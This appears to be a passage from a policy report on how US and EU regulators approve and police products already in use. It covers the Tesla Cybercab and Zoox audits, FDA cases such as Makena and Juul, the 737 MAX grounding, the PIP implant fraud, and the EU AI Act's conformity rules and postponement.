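The 2025 exemption was for a demonstration, and Zoox had told NHTSA that it would not charge fares through its app. NHTSA approved Zoox's commercial petition in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. The approval allowed Zoox to charge passengers, four years after it had certified the vehicle. By law, Zoox can produce no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles a year.

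### The Cybercab: paid rides from the first day

Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi, also without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the car to all applicable standards, and it began paid rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA estimated that the audit covered 1,000 vehicles. It planned to examine how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply to the car.

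NHTSA then issued a special order on 10 September with 21 requests. Several concerned whether Tesla had attached temporary controls to show compliance and then removed them, though NHTSA did not allege this in the order. According to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026), NHTSA asked whether a person could drive the car with such controls, whether Tesla had relied on them, and how removing them would fit with the federal ban on disabling required safety equipment. NHTSA also quoted the foot-control rule in standard 135 and asked how the car met it. Tesla had to hand over any evidence that the car failed a standard, including tests it considered invalid.

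Lambert thinks Tesla's likely defence is that rules written for cars with drivers do not apply to a car without one. Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer and got until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Tesla met the new deadline but marked the whole reply as confidential. The public therefore does not know whether Tesla used the defence Lambert describes and cannot judge whether the Cybercab complies. NHTSA also withheld the attachments to Zoox's exemption request because the company asked it to. By early December, NHTSA had announced no finding on the Cybercab.

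Tesla kept expanding during the audit. On 13 November it put the Cybercab on sale to the public at $29,990, with a compulsory subscription of $299 a month and first deliveries possible in December (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). The taxi service reached Dallas, its second city, by 19 November (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). By the end of November the Texas register listed 1,107 Cybercabs, 285 of them added in a single day (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Hale also reported that riders had logged only 518, so it is uncertain how many were carrying passengers.

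### What each route cost and gained

| | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified | July 2022 (announced) | By 3 September 2026 |
| Audit query opened | March 2023 | 3 September 2026 |
| Vehicles | 64 in the audit | 1,107 on the Texas register after 12 weeks |
| Permission to charge passengers | July 2026, by exemption | None sought; paid rides from 3 September 2026 |
| Annual limit | 2,500 | None |
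| Position in early December 2026 | Exempt, audit closed | Audit open, no finding |

By taking this route, Zoox went about four years without fares and gave up the right to describe its vehicle as compliant. It also accepted a production limit that would severely constrain a company that wanted to build millions of cars. In return, its legal position does not depend on winning an argument about what old standards mean. NHTSA got to inspect the vehicle while the fleet was still tiny, so any mistake would have affected few people.

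Tesla has gained fares, a head start and the freedom to build as many cars as it likes. In return, it risks NHTSA rejecting its reading, and being wrong would cost more with each car it builds. Tesla still owns nearly all Cybercabs and could withdraw them overnight. Once it starts selling them, a recall would have to reach private owners. Potter reports in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* that Tesla plans only a small first batch, as a pilot, which keeps this risk low for now.

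The possible fine is a minor part of Tesla's calculation. Lambert puts the maximum for failing to answer the special order fully and truthfully at $139 million, and the same ceiling applies to a related series of unlawful sales. That is the list price of about 4,600 Cybercabs, while Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has talked of two million in the US, which would bring in roughly $60 billion. A recall is a much bigger threat, because Tesla would have to repair, replace or refund the cars, and it may not be easy to add a brake pedal to a car designed without one. Unlike Dunnock, the fictional AI developer whose model was already retired when the order came, Tesla would still have its product on the road.

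The timing of any order is hard to predict. The Cybercab audit would close in February 2029 if it lasts as long as Zoox's, or in July 2029 if it takes the 1,053 days in the Inspector General's sample. It could well be quicker, because NHTSA has already worked through much the same legal question with Zoox and sent Tesla a special order a week after the rides began.

The standards may change before the dispute is settled. In June 2026, the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only for autonomous driving (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). The proposal is one of eight revisions NHTSA has under way, which also cover windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors. The agency hopes to finish them within months. *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (Axios, 2026) describes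 Tesla as betting that its reading of the standards will survive or that the rules will change before the dispute has consequences.

A new standard would not automatically clear the cars Tesla built under the old one. NHTSA has said explicitly that existing standards stay in force until it finishes revising them. But if the agency decides that driverless cars do not need pedals, Tesla could argue fairly convincingly that any earlier breach was inconsequential to safety. The delay would then have let Tesla skip the wait that Zoox accepted, with little harm to anyone except Zoox. If the audit instead finds a real hazard, thousands of people may already have ridden in the cars.

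## US drugs, medical devices and aircraft: approval before use

Tesla could start paid rides in the Cybercab after certifying the vehicle itself, and NHTSA asked questions afterwards. A new drug, however, needs approval before use from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also covers medical devices and tobacco products, and a new airliner needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). These agencies sometimes approve a product that turns out to be useless or dangerous, and they can then take years to get it off the market.

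### How the FDA approves a drug

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. The trials may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects, so this step is notify-and-wait. Phase I trials look for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test the drug's effectiveness and safety in patients. The company then sends the FDA all its results in a new drug application. According to a Supreme Court opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the FDA has had to refuse drugs that lack "substantial evidence" that they work since 1962, and to withdraw earlier approvals if that evidence is missing.

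The FDA aims to decide on most drugs with a new active ingredient within about a year of the company's application, which allows for a 60-day initial check and ten months of review. The target is about eight months for drugs that would significantly improve treatment of a serious condition. In June 2025 the agency announced a pilot scheme that aims to decide on a few drugs of national priority in one to two months. Fees from drug companies pay for much of this work. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) credits the fees with keeping reviews well resourced, but objects that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews.

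Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that a simple copy of FDA approval would suit AI. They note that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments done before the decision, rather than from the review. They also explain that drug companies earn most from their newest drugs, so even a profitable company needs the FDA's goodwill for its next application. A drug company that cheats on one product may therefore wait longer for approval of the next, whereas Dunnock, the fictional AI developer, could treat each model's penalty as a separate cost.

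The AI Now Institute found that the FDA has the most power over a product just before it goes on sale, and that both its ability to act and its record of success drop significantly afterwards.

### Accelerated approval and the lighter route for devices

Patients with a serious disease and no good treatment may not want to wait for a full set of trials, so the FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a drug's effect on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, the measure might be tumour shrinkage rather than survival. The company must then run a confirmatory trial while it sells the drug, and the FDA may withdraw the approval if that trial fails.

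How much review a medical device needs depends on its risk. Most of the simplest devices, such as tongue depressors, need none. The riskiest, such as heart valves, need premarket approval, and the maker has to provide the evidence that the device is safe and effective. The FDA aims to decide within 180 days, or 320 if it consults an outside panel. These targets exclude time spent waiting for the company, so the FDA also aims for an average of 285 calendar days with the waiting included.

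Most devices that need a review use a lighter route called *510(k)*, after a section of the drug law. The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA aims to answer within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker, and within an average of 112 calendar days in total. In a 1996 case, the Supreme Court said the FDA spent about 20 hours on a 510(k) submission, compared with 1,200 on a premarket approval. The hours have surely changed since then, but a 510(k) review is still less thorough.

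Under 510(k), the FDA can clear a device because it is similar to an older one, but that similarity does not show that either device is safe. Each device can also serve as the comparison for the next, so a series of small changes can lead to a device very different from any the FDA examined closely. DePuy's ASR metal hip reached the US market this way, without clinical trials. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide.

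Since the end of 2022, the FDA has had explicit legal power to approve a plan of future changes together with a medical device, which gives it some flexibility for products that change often. The maker can then update the device within the plan without applying again.

### How the FDA stops a product on sale

The FDA usually starts by sending a warning letter or asking the company for a recall. It can order recalls of dangerous devices, but not of most drugs. If the company refuses, the agency can go to court in two ways, and it needs the Justice Department for both.

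The first is *seizure*, in which the government files a case against the goods themselves and US marshals take them from the warehouse. An owner who wants them back has to contest the case, and the goods stay locked up in the meantime. A seizure covers only the goods the marshals take, and the company could go on making more elsewhere, so the government can also ask a judge for an injunction ordering the company to stop.

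The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval without going to court, but it must first offer the company a hearing. The drug normally stays on sale during this process. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval immediately if a drug is an "imminent hazard" to public health, but may not delegate this power.

Congress created this power in 1962, and no Secretary used it until 1977. The drug was phenformin, a treatment for adult-onset diabetes. It could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the patients who developed it. The FDA's outside advisers voted unanimously in October 1976 to take phenformin off the market. A consumer organisation, the Health Research Group, petitioned for an emergency suspension on 22 April 1977. The FDA began the ordinary withdrawal process two weeks later, with hearings due in October, and the Secretary suspended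 the drug on 25 July.

The Secretary's case rested on the number of people who would die during the ordinary process. FDA staff estimated 4 to 60 deaths a month. The Secretary thought a final decision could take another six to twelve months, and that 10 to 700 people might die in that time. The Secretary also considered how likely the ordinary process was to end in withdrawal, what would happen to patients who had to stop suddenly, and whether a milder step such as a new label would work. The order allowed 90 days for the market to wind down and let a small number of patients who needed the drug keep getting it.

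Seven doctors and six patients sued, arguing that an imminent hazard must mean a crisis and that much of the data was old. In *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), Judge Corcoran refused to block the suspension. Corcoran reasoned that a hazard was imminent if serious harm was likely during the time the ordinary process would take. The judge found that the Secretary's decision had a rational basis, but did not decide which side was right about the medicine.

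Phenformin stayed on general sale for a year after the advisers' vote. It is apparently the only drug on which a Secretary has used the power, probably in part because companies tend to withdraw a drug themselves when there is strong evidence that it is dangerous. The power also doesn't suit a drug whose only problem is that it doesn't work, as was the case with Makena.

### Makena: four years on sale after the trial failed

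Makena was a weekly injection meant to prevent premature birth. On 3 February 2011, the FDA gave it accelerated approval for women who had already had one baby early. In the trial behind the approval, women who took the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The trial had not shown that their babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second trial to find out.

The second trial enrolled nearly four times as many women. It found no significant effect on the babies' health, and no significant effect on early births either. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, sets out most of what followed:

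| Date | Event | Months since the failed trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2019 | Makena's owner, AMAG, reports the result | 0 |
| October 2019 | FDA advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal | 7 |
| 5 October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | 19 |
| 14 October 2020 | AMAG asks for a hearing | 19 |
| 18 August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing | 29 |
| 17–19 October 2022 | Hearing takes place | 43 |
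| 6 April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval | 49 |

This is legally an expedited procedure. The company had 15 days to ask for a hearing and 30 more to send its evidence, though the FDA extended the evidence deadline. The agency took ten months to grant the hearing. Choosing committee members, framing the questions for them and settling disputes over documents took another 14 months.

Covis, which had bought AMAG, agreed that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit. But it argued that the women in that trial, most of them outside the US, had been at lower risk. It wanted to keep selling the drug while it ran more studies. The FDA's drug centre replied that it had found no effect in any of the trial's planned subgroups, and that Covis had chosen some of its new analyses after seeing the results. The advisers voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified a benefit, and 13 to 1, with one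 abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena worked. Fortune (2023) reported that Covis had given in to FDA pressure by the time of the final decision.

That decision took effect the day the FDA announced it. According to the FDA (2023), it also ended the approvals of eight generic versions.

Makena's owners broke no rule by selling the drug, because its approval was valid until the last day, so they faced no fine for those 49 months of sales. In the formula for Dunnock, F was zero and each month of delay was a gain. At its peak, the drug had brought in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In 2022, a patient could still be getting weekly injections that the FDA's drug centre had considered ineffective for two years.

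Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and companies must report on progress every six months. Failing to pursue the trial diligently is now a violation in itself. To withdraw an approval, the FDA must give notice and reasons, take public comments, and offer the company a meeting and a written appeal, but it no longer has to hold a hearing like Makena's. If the company asks, the FDA must also consult outside advisers unless it has already done so on that question.

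The new procedure did not apply to Makena, because the FDA had already proposed withdrawing it. The FDA first used the procedure on Pepaxto, a cancer drug, and took about seven and a half months from proposal in July 2023 to final decision in February 2024. For Makena, the time from proposal to final decision was 30 months. But Pepaxto was an easier case, since its maker had stopped selling it in the US in 2021 and had less to gain from delay.

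### Juul: on sale for ten years before authorisation

The e-cigarette maker Juul Labs started selling its device in 2015. The FDA extended its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes only in 2016, and the law then required authorisation even for products already in shops. For a time, the agency chose not to enforce this requirement against companies that applied by a deadline. Juul applied on 29 July 2020.

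The FDA refused to authorize Juul's products on 23 June 2022. It said that Juul's data were insufficient and conflicting on whether the products could damage DNA and whether harmful chemicals leached from the liquid pods. The order required Juul to stop selling and distributing the products (Ducharme, 2022). The FDA rejected Juul's request to suspend the order, but a federal appeals court suspended it on 24 June, so shops could go on selling the products (NACS, *Juul Wins Temporary Stay of FDA Marketing Denial Order*, 2022). On 5 July the FDA itself suspended the order because it had found scientific issues that needed more review (Fortune, 2022).

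The order had therefore been in force for about a day. The FDA cancelled it on 6 June 2024, partly because of court rulings on other e-cigarette makers, and put Juul's applications back under review (FDA, 2024). The agency said the law still required authorisation for every e-cigarette on the market, including Juul's. Juul nevertheless said its products would stay on sale during the review, according to CSP Daily News.

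The FDA authorised the device and its tobacco and menthol pods on 17 July 2025, almost five years after the application. It relied partly on a two-year study in which many adult smokers switched completely to Juul, and on new information the company sent in reply to the agency's questions. National Law Review's *FDA Authorizes JUUL Labs ENDS Products for U.S. Market* (2025) noted that Juul was still one of the five most popular brands among students who vape.

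It is hard to say whether the delay did harm. If the 2022 order had stood, the FDA would have removed a product that it later judged worth allowing. But Juul supplied some of the evidence only after the refusal, and it might have done so sooner if its products had been off the shelves. For ten years, an approval requirement worked much like self-certification, partly because of the agency's workload. By the autumn of 2023, the FDA had received applications covering more than 26 million tobacco products.

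Under the FDA's *Marketing Granted Orders* for Juul, any modification to an authorised product makes it a new tobacco product that needs its own review, though the company can reuse parts of the old application.

### Aircraft: three certificates, partly checked by the maker

An airliner needs three kinds of FAA certificate. The *type certificate* covers the design. The *production certificate* allows a company to build copies once the FAA is satisfied that its factory and quality checks will reproduce the design. The *airworthiness certificate* confirms that an individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly.

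The FAA has too few specialists to do all this checking itself, so it delegates some of it to qualified people outside the agency, as US law allows. Large manufacturers can get a standing authorisation under which their own employees examine designs and sign documents on the FAA's behalf. Because the manufacturer pays these employees, part of the approval comes close to self-certification. In 2020 the House of Representatives' transport committee concluded that this arrangement had compromised the oversight of Boeing, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

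Congress kept delegation but tightened it at the end of 2020. The FAA now has to approve the individuals who do the delegated work, and managers may not interfere with them. In 2019, the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. It did not let Boeing resume until September 2025, when the two began issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

### Airworthiness directives and emergency orders

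After approval, the FAA's usual tool is the *airworthiness directive*, a rule that requires owners to inspect or repair an aircraft or to limit how they fly it. The FAA normally publishes a draft and takes comments, but in an emergency it can skip this and make the directive binding on receipt.

The FAA can also issue an emergency order that takes effect immediately, without a hearing or a court's permission. NHTSA has no such power over cars. The FAA also doesn't need to find a breach first if safety requires the action.

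Whether an appeal suspends an FAA action depends on the type of action. A company or pilot whose certificate the FAA suspends or revokes can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency. The appeal puts the FAA's action on hold unless it is an emergency action. In that case, the certificate holder has 48 hours to ask the board to review whether there is an emergency, and the board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. Challenges to directives and orders that cover a whole fleet go to a federal court of appeals instead, and the directives and orders stay in force during the case unless the court suspends them.

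The FAA can enforce its rules within a few days once it decides to act, but deciding can take much longer, as it did with the 737 MAX.

### The 737 MAX: 135 days from the first crash to the grounding

Boeing's 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft that airlines had flown since the 1960s. Its larger engines were mounted higher and further forward, which made the control column feel lighter near a stall than FAA rules allow. To meet those rules, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down automatically.

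MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly showed a steep climb, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots corrected this with the electric switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later, and it could keep doing so until they could no longer control the aircraft.

Boeing also had a financial stake in the details of the approval. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2011 contract in which Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the older model. The committee estimated that Boeing would have owed nearly $400 million if the FAA had required simulator training. Boeing announced in 2014 that pilots would not need this training, two years before the FAA made a provisional decision. The FAA certified the MAX in March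 2017, after a review of about five years, without requiring simulator training.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA received the flight data on 4 November, assessed the risk the next day and issued an emergency airworthiness directive on 7 November. The directive told pilots how to respond if the aircraft wrongly pushed its nose down. The FAA (2022) explains that the crew on the aircraft's previous flight had experienced the same fault, used the standard checklist and landed safely. The agency concluded that an average crew could do the same.

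The MAX kept flying while Boeing redesigned the software. On 27 November, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the fix might take about six weeks.

The FAA's fuller risk analysis, dated 3 December according to TravelPulse's *Document Shows FAA Predicted More Fatal Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*, estimated that the MAX could have as many as 15 fatal accidents over the fleet's service life if Boeing left the system unchanged (FlightGlobal). According to The Columbian, the exact figure was 15.4, and the FAA must issue at least a directive for anything above 0.02.

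The FAA could read that number as a low short-term risk rather than a reason to ground the aircraft. Fifteen accidents spread evenly over about 40 years is one every two and a half years. At that rate, the chance of a crash between 3 December and the date of the second accident was about 10% if the whole future fleet of thousands was already flying, and lower with only a few hundred in service. The agency was also counting on its directive and a quick software fix. Its administrator, Steve Dickson, later defended the decision not to ground the aircraft by saying the FAA had thought the directive sufficient (Aerospace America).

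The estimate depended on how pilots would react. AIN (2019) reported that the FAA assumed 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and respond within 10 seconds. If ten crews in 100 had failed instead of one, the expected number of accidents would have been about ten times as high, other things being equal. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The House committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

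The FAA reviewed the original certification in early 2019 and found no breach of its rules. On 10 March, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The next day, the FAA (2019) told other regulators that it did not yet have data to draw conclusions from or act on. China grounded its MAX fleet that day, and the EU's aviation regulator followed on 12 March. Satellite data and wreckage then linked the two accidents, and the FAA issued its emergency grounding order on 13 March, three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first.

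The FAA had the legal power to ground the MAX in November. It waited because it believed its estimate of how crews would behave and did not treat the uncertainty in that estimate as a reason to stop flights. China and the EU grounded the plane on less evidence. If the FAA had grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash, airlines would have lost the use of several hundred aircraft because of a risk the FAA thought pilots could handle, but 157 people would not have died in the second crash.

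The FAA kept the MAX grounded in the US until November 2020. Boeing had to make MCAS use two sensors, limit how far it could push the nose down and stop it from activating repeatedly. Pilots had to take special training. While making these changes, Boeing also found that some wiring breached an FAA separation rule, a problem the original review had missed. The grounding gave Boeing a strong reason to finish the work, because it could not deliver the aircraft to US airlines until it had satisfied the agency.

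The FAA moved faster in January 2024, when a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, it grounded about 170 aircraft with the same panel design. It also limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month until it was satisfied with the company's quality control, and kept that limit until October 2025, when it raised it to 42. Boeing could keep selling aircraft during the investigation, but it could not gain by expanding production.

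### What approval costs and what it prevents

Thalidomide is the best-known case in which reviewing a drug before sale prevented harm. The sedative caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. When an American company applied to sell it in 1960, US law used a notify-and-wait system, in which a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept sending the application back as incomplete until news of the birth defects arrived from Germany. A less persistent reviewer could have let the drug through by doing nothing. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require FDA approval before a drug could be sold.

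The harm that approval prevents is usually harder to count, because the dangerous drug never goes on sale. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. Many of them don't work or have serious side effects, but nobody knows how many of those would have gone on sale if approval weren't required.

The harm from delay is also hard to see, since patients who die waiting for a drug rarely know it exists. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Later researchers found that the number of new drugs had also fallen in Britain, though by less, so the law probably explains only part of the US decline.

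Better evidence comes from 1992, when drug companies began paying the FDA fees in return for faster reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. By these estimates, the old reviews had been too slow.

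Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that companies were several times more likely to withdraw a drug for safety reasons if the FDA had approved it in the last two months before its deadline. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the pattern is real, rushing a decision at the end of a review is worse than deciding quickly because the agency has enough reviewers. The FDA can also move fast when it makes a product its first priority. In 2020 it authorised Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use in three weeks, after trials with more than 40,000 participants.

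The right level of caution also depends on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. They concluded that for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the FDA should accept roughly ten times its usual risk of approving an ineffective drug. For milder diseases, the usual standard could be about right or too lax.

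All of these studies compare faster approval with slower approval, or stricter with looser. They do not show what would happen if no approval were required, and there is little recent evidence on that because almost every rich country has required approval for drugs since the 1960s.

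## European conformity assessment: some makers certify, some need an outside body

For most manufactured goods in the European Union, from toys to pacemakers, EU law sets the safety requirements, and either the maker or an outside assessor checks the product against them. No government agency decides whether these products may go into use, as the FDA does for drugs and the FAA does for airliners, though new medicines, cars and aircraft have their own approval systems in the EU. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, uses the method of checking by the maker or an outside assessor for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and medical devices.

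### From the requirements to the CE mark

Each EU product law lists *essential requirements*, which are broad goals. For example, a toy for a small child must not have parts the child could choke on. European standards organisations then write *harmonised standards*, which give the measurements and tests. If a maker follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has accepted, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A maker that doesn't follow the standard has to show compliance in some other way.

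The maker tests the product, writes the technical documentation and signs a *declaration of conformity*, which makes it legally responsible for the claim that the product complies. It then puts the CE mark on the product. In many cases nobody outside the company has examined the product, though shoppers may take the mark for a government seal of approval.

Riskier products need a notified body. A toymaker can assess its own toy if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the toy's hazards. Otherwise, a notified body has to examine a sample. A breast implant always needs a notified body.

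Notified bodies are often commercial testing companies. A national authority supervises them, but the maker chooses which one to hire and pays the bill. Drug companies also pay fees to the FDA, but they cannot take an application to a rival agency. A notified body risks losing customers if it is much stricter than its competitors, though it also risks losing its authorisation if it is too lax.

The system works badly when standards are late. In *European product act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Ashton (2026) describes slow delivery of standards as a long-standing problem. In June 2026, EU negotiators agreed that the Commission could write substitutes, called common specifications, under a range of product laws. It can skip asking the standards organisations first only as a last resort, and the power lasts 48 months.

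### PIP: eight visits that missed a fraud

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French maker of breast implants. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system and its design documents, which specified medical-grade silicone gel. From about 2001, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

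TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or look at PIP's business records. The records would probably have shown that the company was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it made.

The French medical-device regulator noticed reports of unusually frequent ruptures. It inspected the factory in March 2010, found the industrial gel and suspended sales about two weeks later. The enforcement delay was therefore about nine years, almost all of it before the regulator detected the problem. A British expert group concluded in 2012 that the implants ruptured at least twice as often as others, but it found no evidence of a long-term threat to health.

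PIP went bankrupt in 2010, so victims turned to TÜV Rheinland for compensation. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a German patient's case that the law did not generally oblige a notified body to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. It had to act only if it had evidence that something was wrong. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

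Document reviews and announced visits can catch an honest maker's mistakes, but they were a poor way to catch PIP, because its documents described a safe implant that the company was often not making.

### What the Medical Device Regulation changed

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied since May 2021, closed some of these gaps. Notified bodies must now audit makers of riskier devices every year, visit without warning at least once every five years, and test samples. Every notified body also had to requalify, and experts from the Commission and other EU countries joined the national authority in assessing it. Makers must provide stronger clinical evidence.

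The new rules created much more work for fewer assessors. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. Getting a certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. Many old certificates were due to expire in May 2024, and hospitals feared shortages. In March 2023, the EU gave makers of the riskiest older devices until the end of 2027 to get new certificates, and makers of the rest until the end of 2028. Some devices will therefore still be on sale under old certificates ten years after the EU adopted the new rules.

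The Commission then planned to loosen the system. In its *2025 Annual Progress Report on Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025), it promised to propose revisions to the device rules by the end of that year, to encourage innovation.

### Checks after the product goes on sale

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities that check products already on the market. The consolidated Market Surveillance Regulation (European Union, 2024) gives them stronger tools than TÜV Rheinland used at PIP. They can inspect a factory unannounced, buy samples under a false identity and take them apart.

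They use these tools on very few products. Ashton reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, or about 46,000 across the EU. Customs checks fell from 203 per million imports in 2022 to 82 in 2024 as online shopping brought in more parcels. In a 2025 operation, 55% of the toys and small electronic goods that authorities checked broke EU rules, and laboratories found that 84% of those they tested were dangerous. The operation targeted imports at particular risk of breaking the rules, so the average product is probably safer. Still, there is a good chance that authorities will never inspect an unsafe one.

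When an authority finds a breach, it tells the company to fix the product, withdraw it from shops or recall it from buyers. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority issues an order. In urgent cases, the authority can act immediately and hear the company afterwards. If the company doesn't fix the problem, the authority must restrict or ban the product, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

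A national ban stops sales in only one country, so EU product laws include a procedure for extending it. The authority that issued the ban notifies the Commission and the other EU countries. If nobody objects within a set period, typically three months, the other countries must act against the product too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides whether the ban is justified, and if it isn't, the country must lift it.

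The ban stays in force during this review unless a national court suspends it. Juul, by contrast, kept selling while the FDA reconsidered its refusal. A company under such a ban loses sales in one country during the review, but it may still be selling in the other 26 EU countries.

### Which AI systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act classes two groups of AI systems as *high-risk*. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and biometric identification. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, when the AI affects safety and the product needs outside assessment. The companies that make these systems, which the Act calls providers, must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight.

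The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who checks that they have done so:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- |
| Hiring, credit, education, infrastructure, policing, migration, justice | The provider alone |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider alone or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, otherwise | A notified body |
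| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the product's own law requires |

So most of the sensitive uses rely on self-certification. Even if a system's use appears in Annex III, its provider can conclude that the system isn't high-risk because it does not pose a significant risk. The provider has to document and register that conclusion, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

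A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, then checks that its development process matches the documentation. When a notified body is involved, it examines the quality system and the documentation, and keeps the quality system under surveillance afterwards (European Commission, *Annex VII*). A notified body is more likely than the provider to spot an omission, but one also reviewed PIP's documents. A provider that can change its software remotely may find it easier than PIP did to show an assessor one product and sell another.

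Frequent updates are also a problem for honest providers. A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new assessment. If the system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The FDA's plans for future changes to devices work in a similar way. If assessments of AI took as long as they have for medical devices, a provider that substantially changed its system every six months would have two or three versions waiting at once.

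### The postponement

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, six days before that date, and changed the timetable:

- For sensitive uses in Annex III, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months.
- For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

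The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to countries that were slow to set up their authorities. The EU had a similar problem with medical devices, where it set a deadline before there were enough assessors to meet it. To ease the shortage of assessors, the Omnibus temporarily lets notified bodies that already assess other regulated products assess the AI in them, if they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for AI designation by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime, and the Commission will write AI requirements into the machinery rules instead.

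A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply doesn't have to meet them until its design changes significantly. One sale before then also exempts later copies of the same model. Siskin, a fictional company, could launch software for screening job applicants in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to private employers for years. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

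The exemption rewards companies that launch just before the deadline, but it helps companies less if their products change quickly. If Siskin rebuilds its software around a new AI model every six months, it would probably lose the exemption at the first rebuild. However, Siskin itself first judges whether a change is significant, and it has a reason to call it minor.

### What an authority can do under Article 79

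Article 79 of the AI Act adapts the product procedure to AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The company has to cooperate, and the authority can demand documents and data. Before the authority can ban the system under Article 79, it must find a breach and give the company a chance to correct it, so an open evaluation alone is not grounds for a ban. If the danger is serious and urgent, the authority may be able to use the faster general powers over unsafe products.

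The time limits start after the finding. The European Commission's *Article 81* gives the limit for the last step:

| Step | Usual limit | Limit for a practice the Act prohibits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The authority evaluates the system | None | None |
| The company corrects, withdraws or recalls it | 15 working days at most | 15 working days at most |
| Other countries or the Commission object to a provisional ban | 3 months | 30 days |
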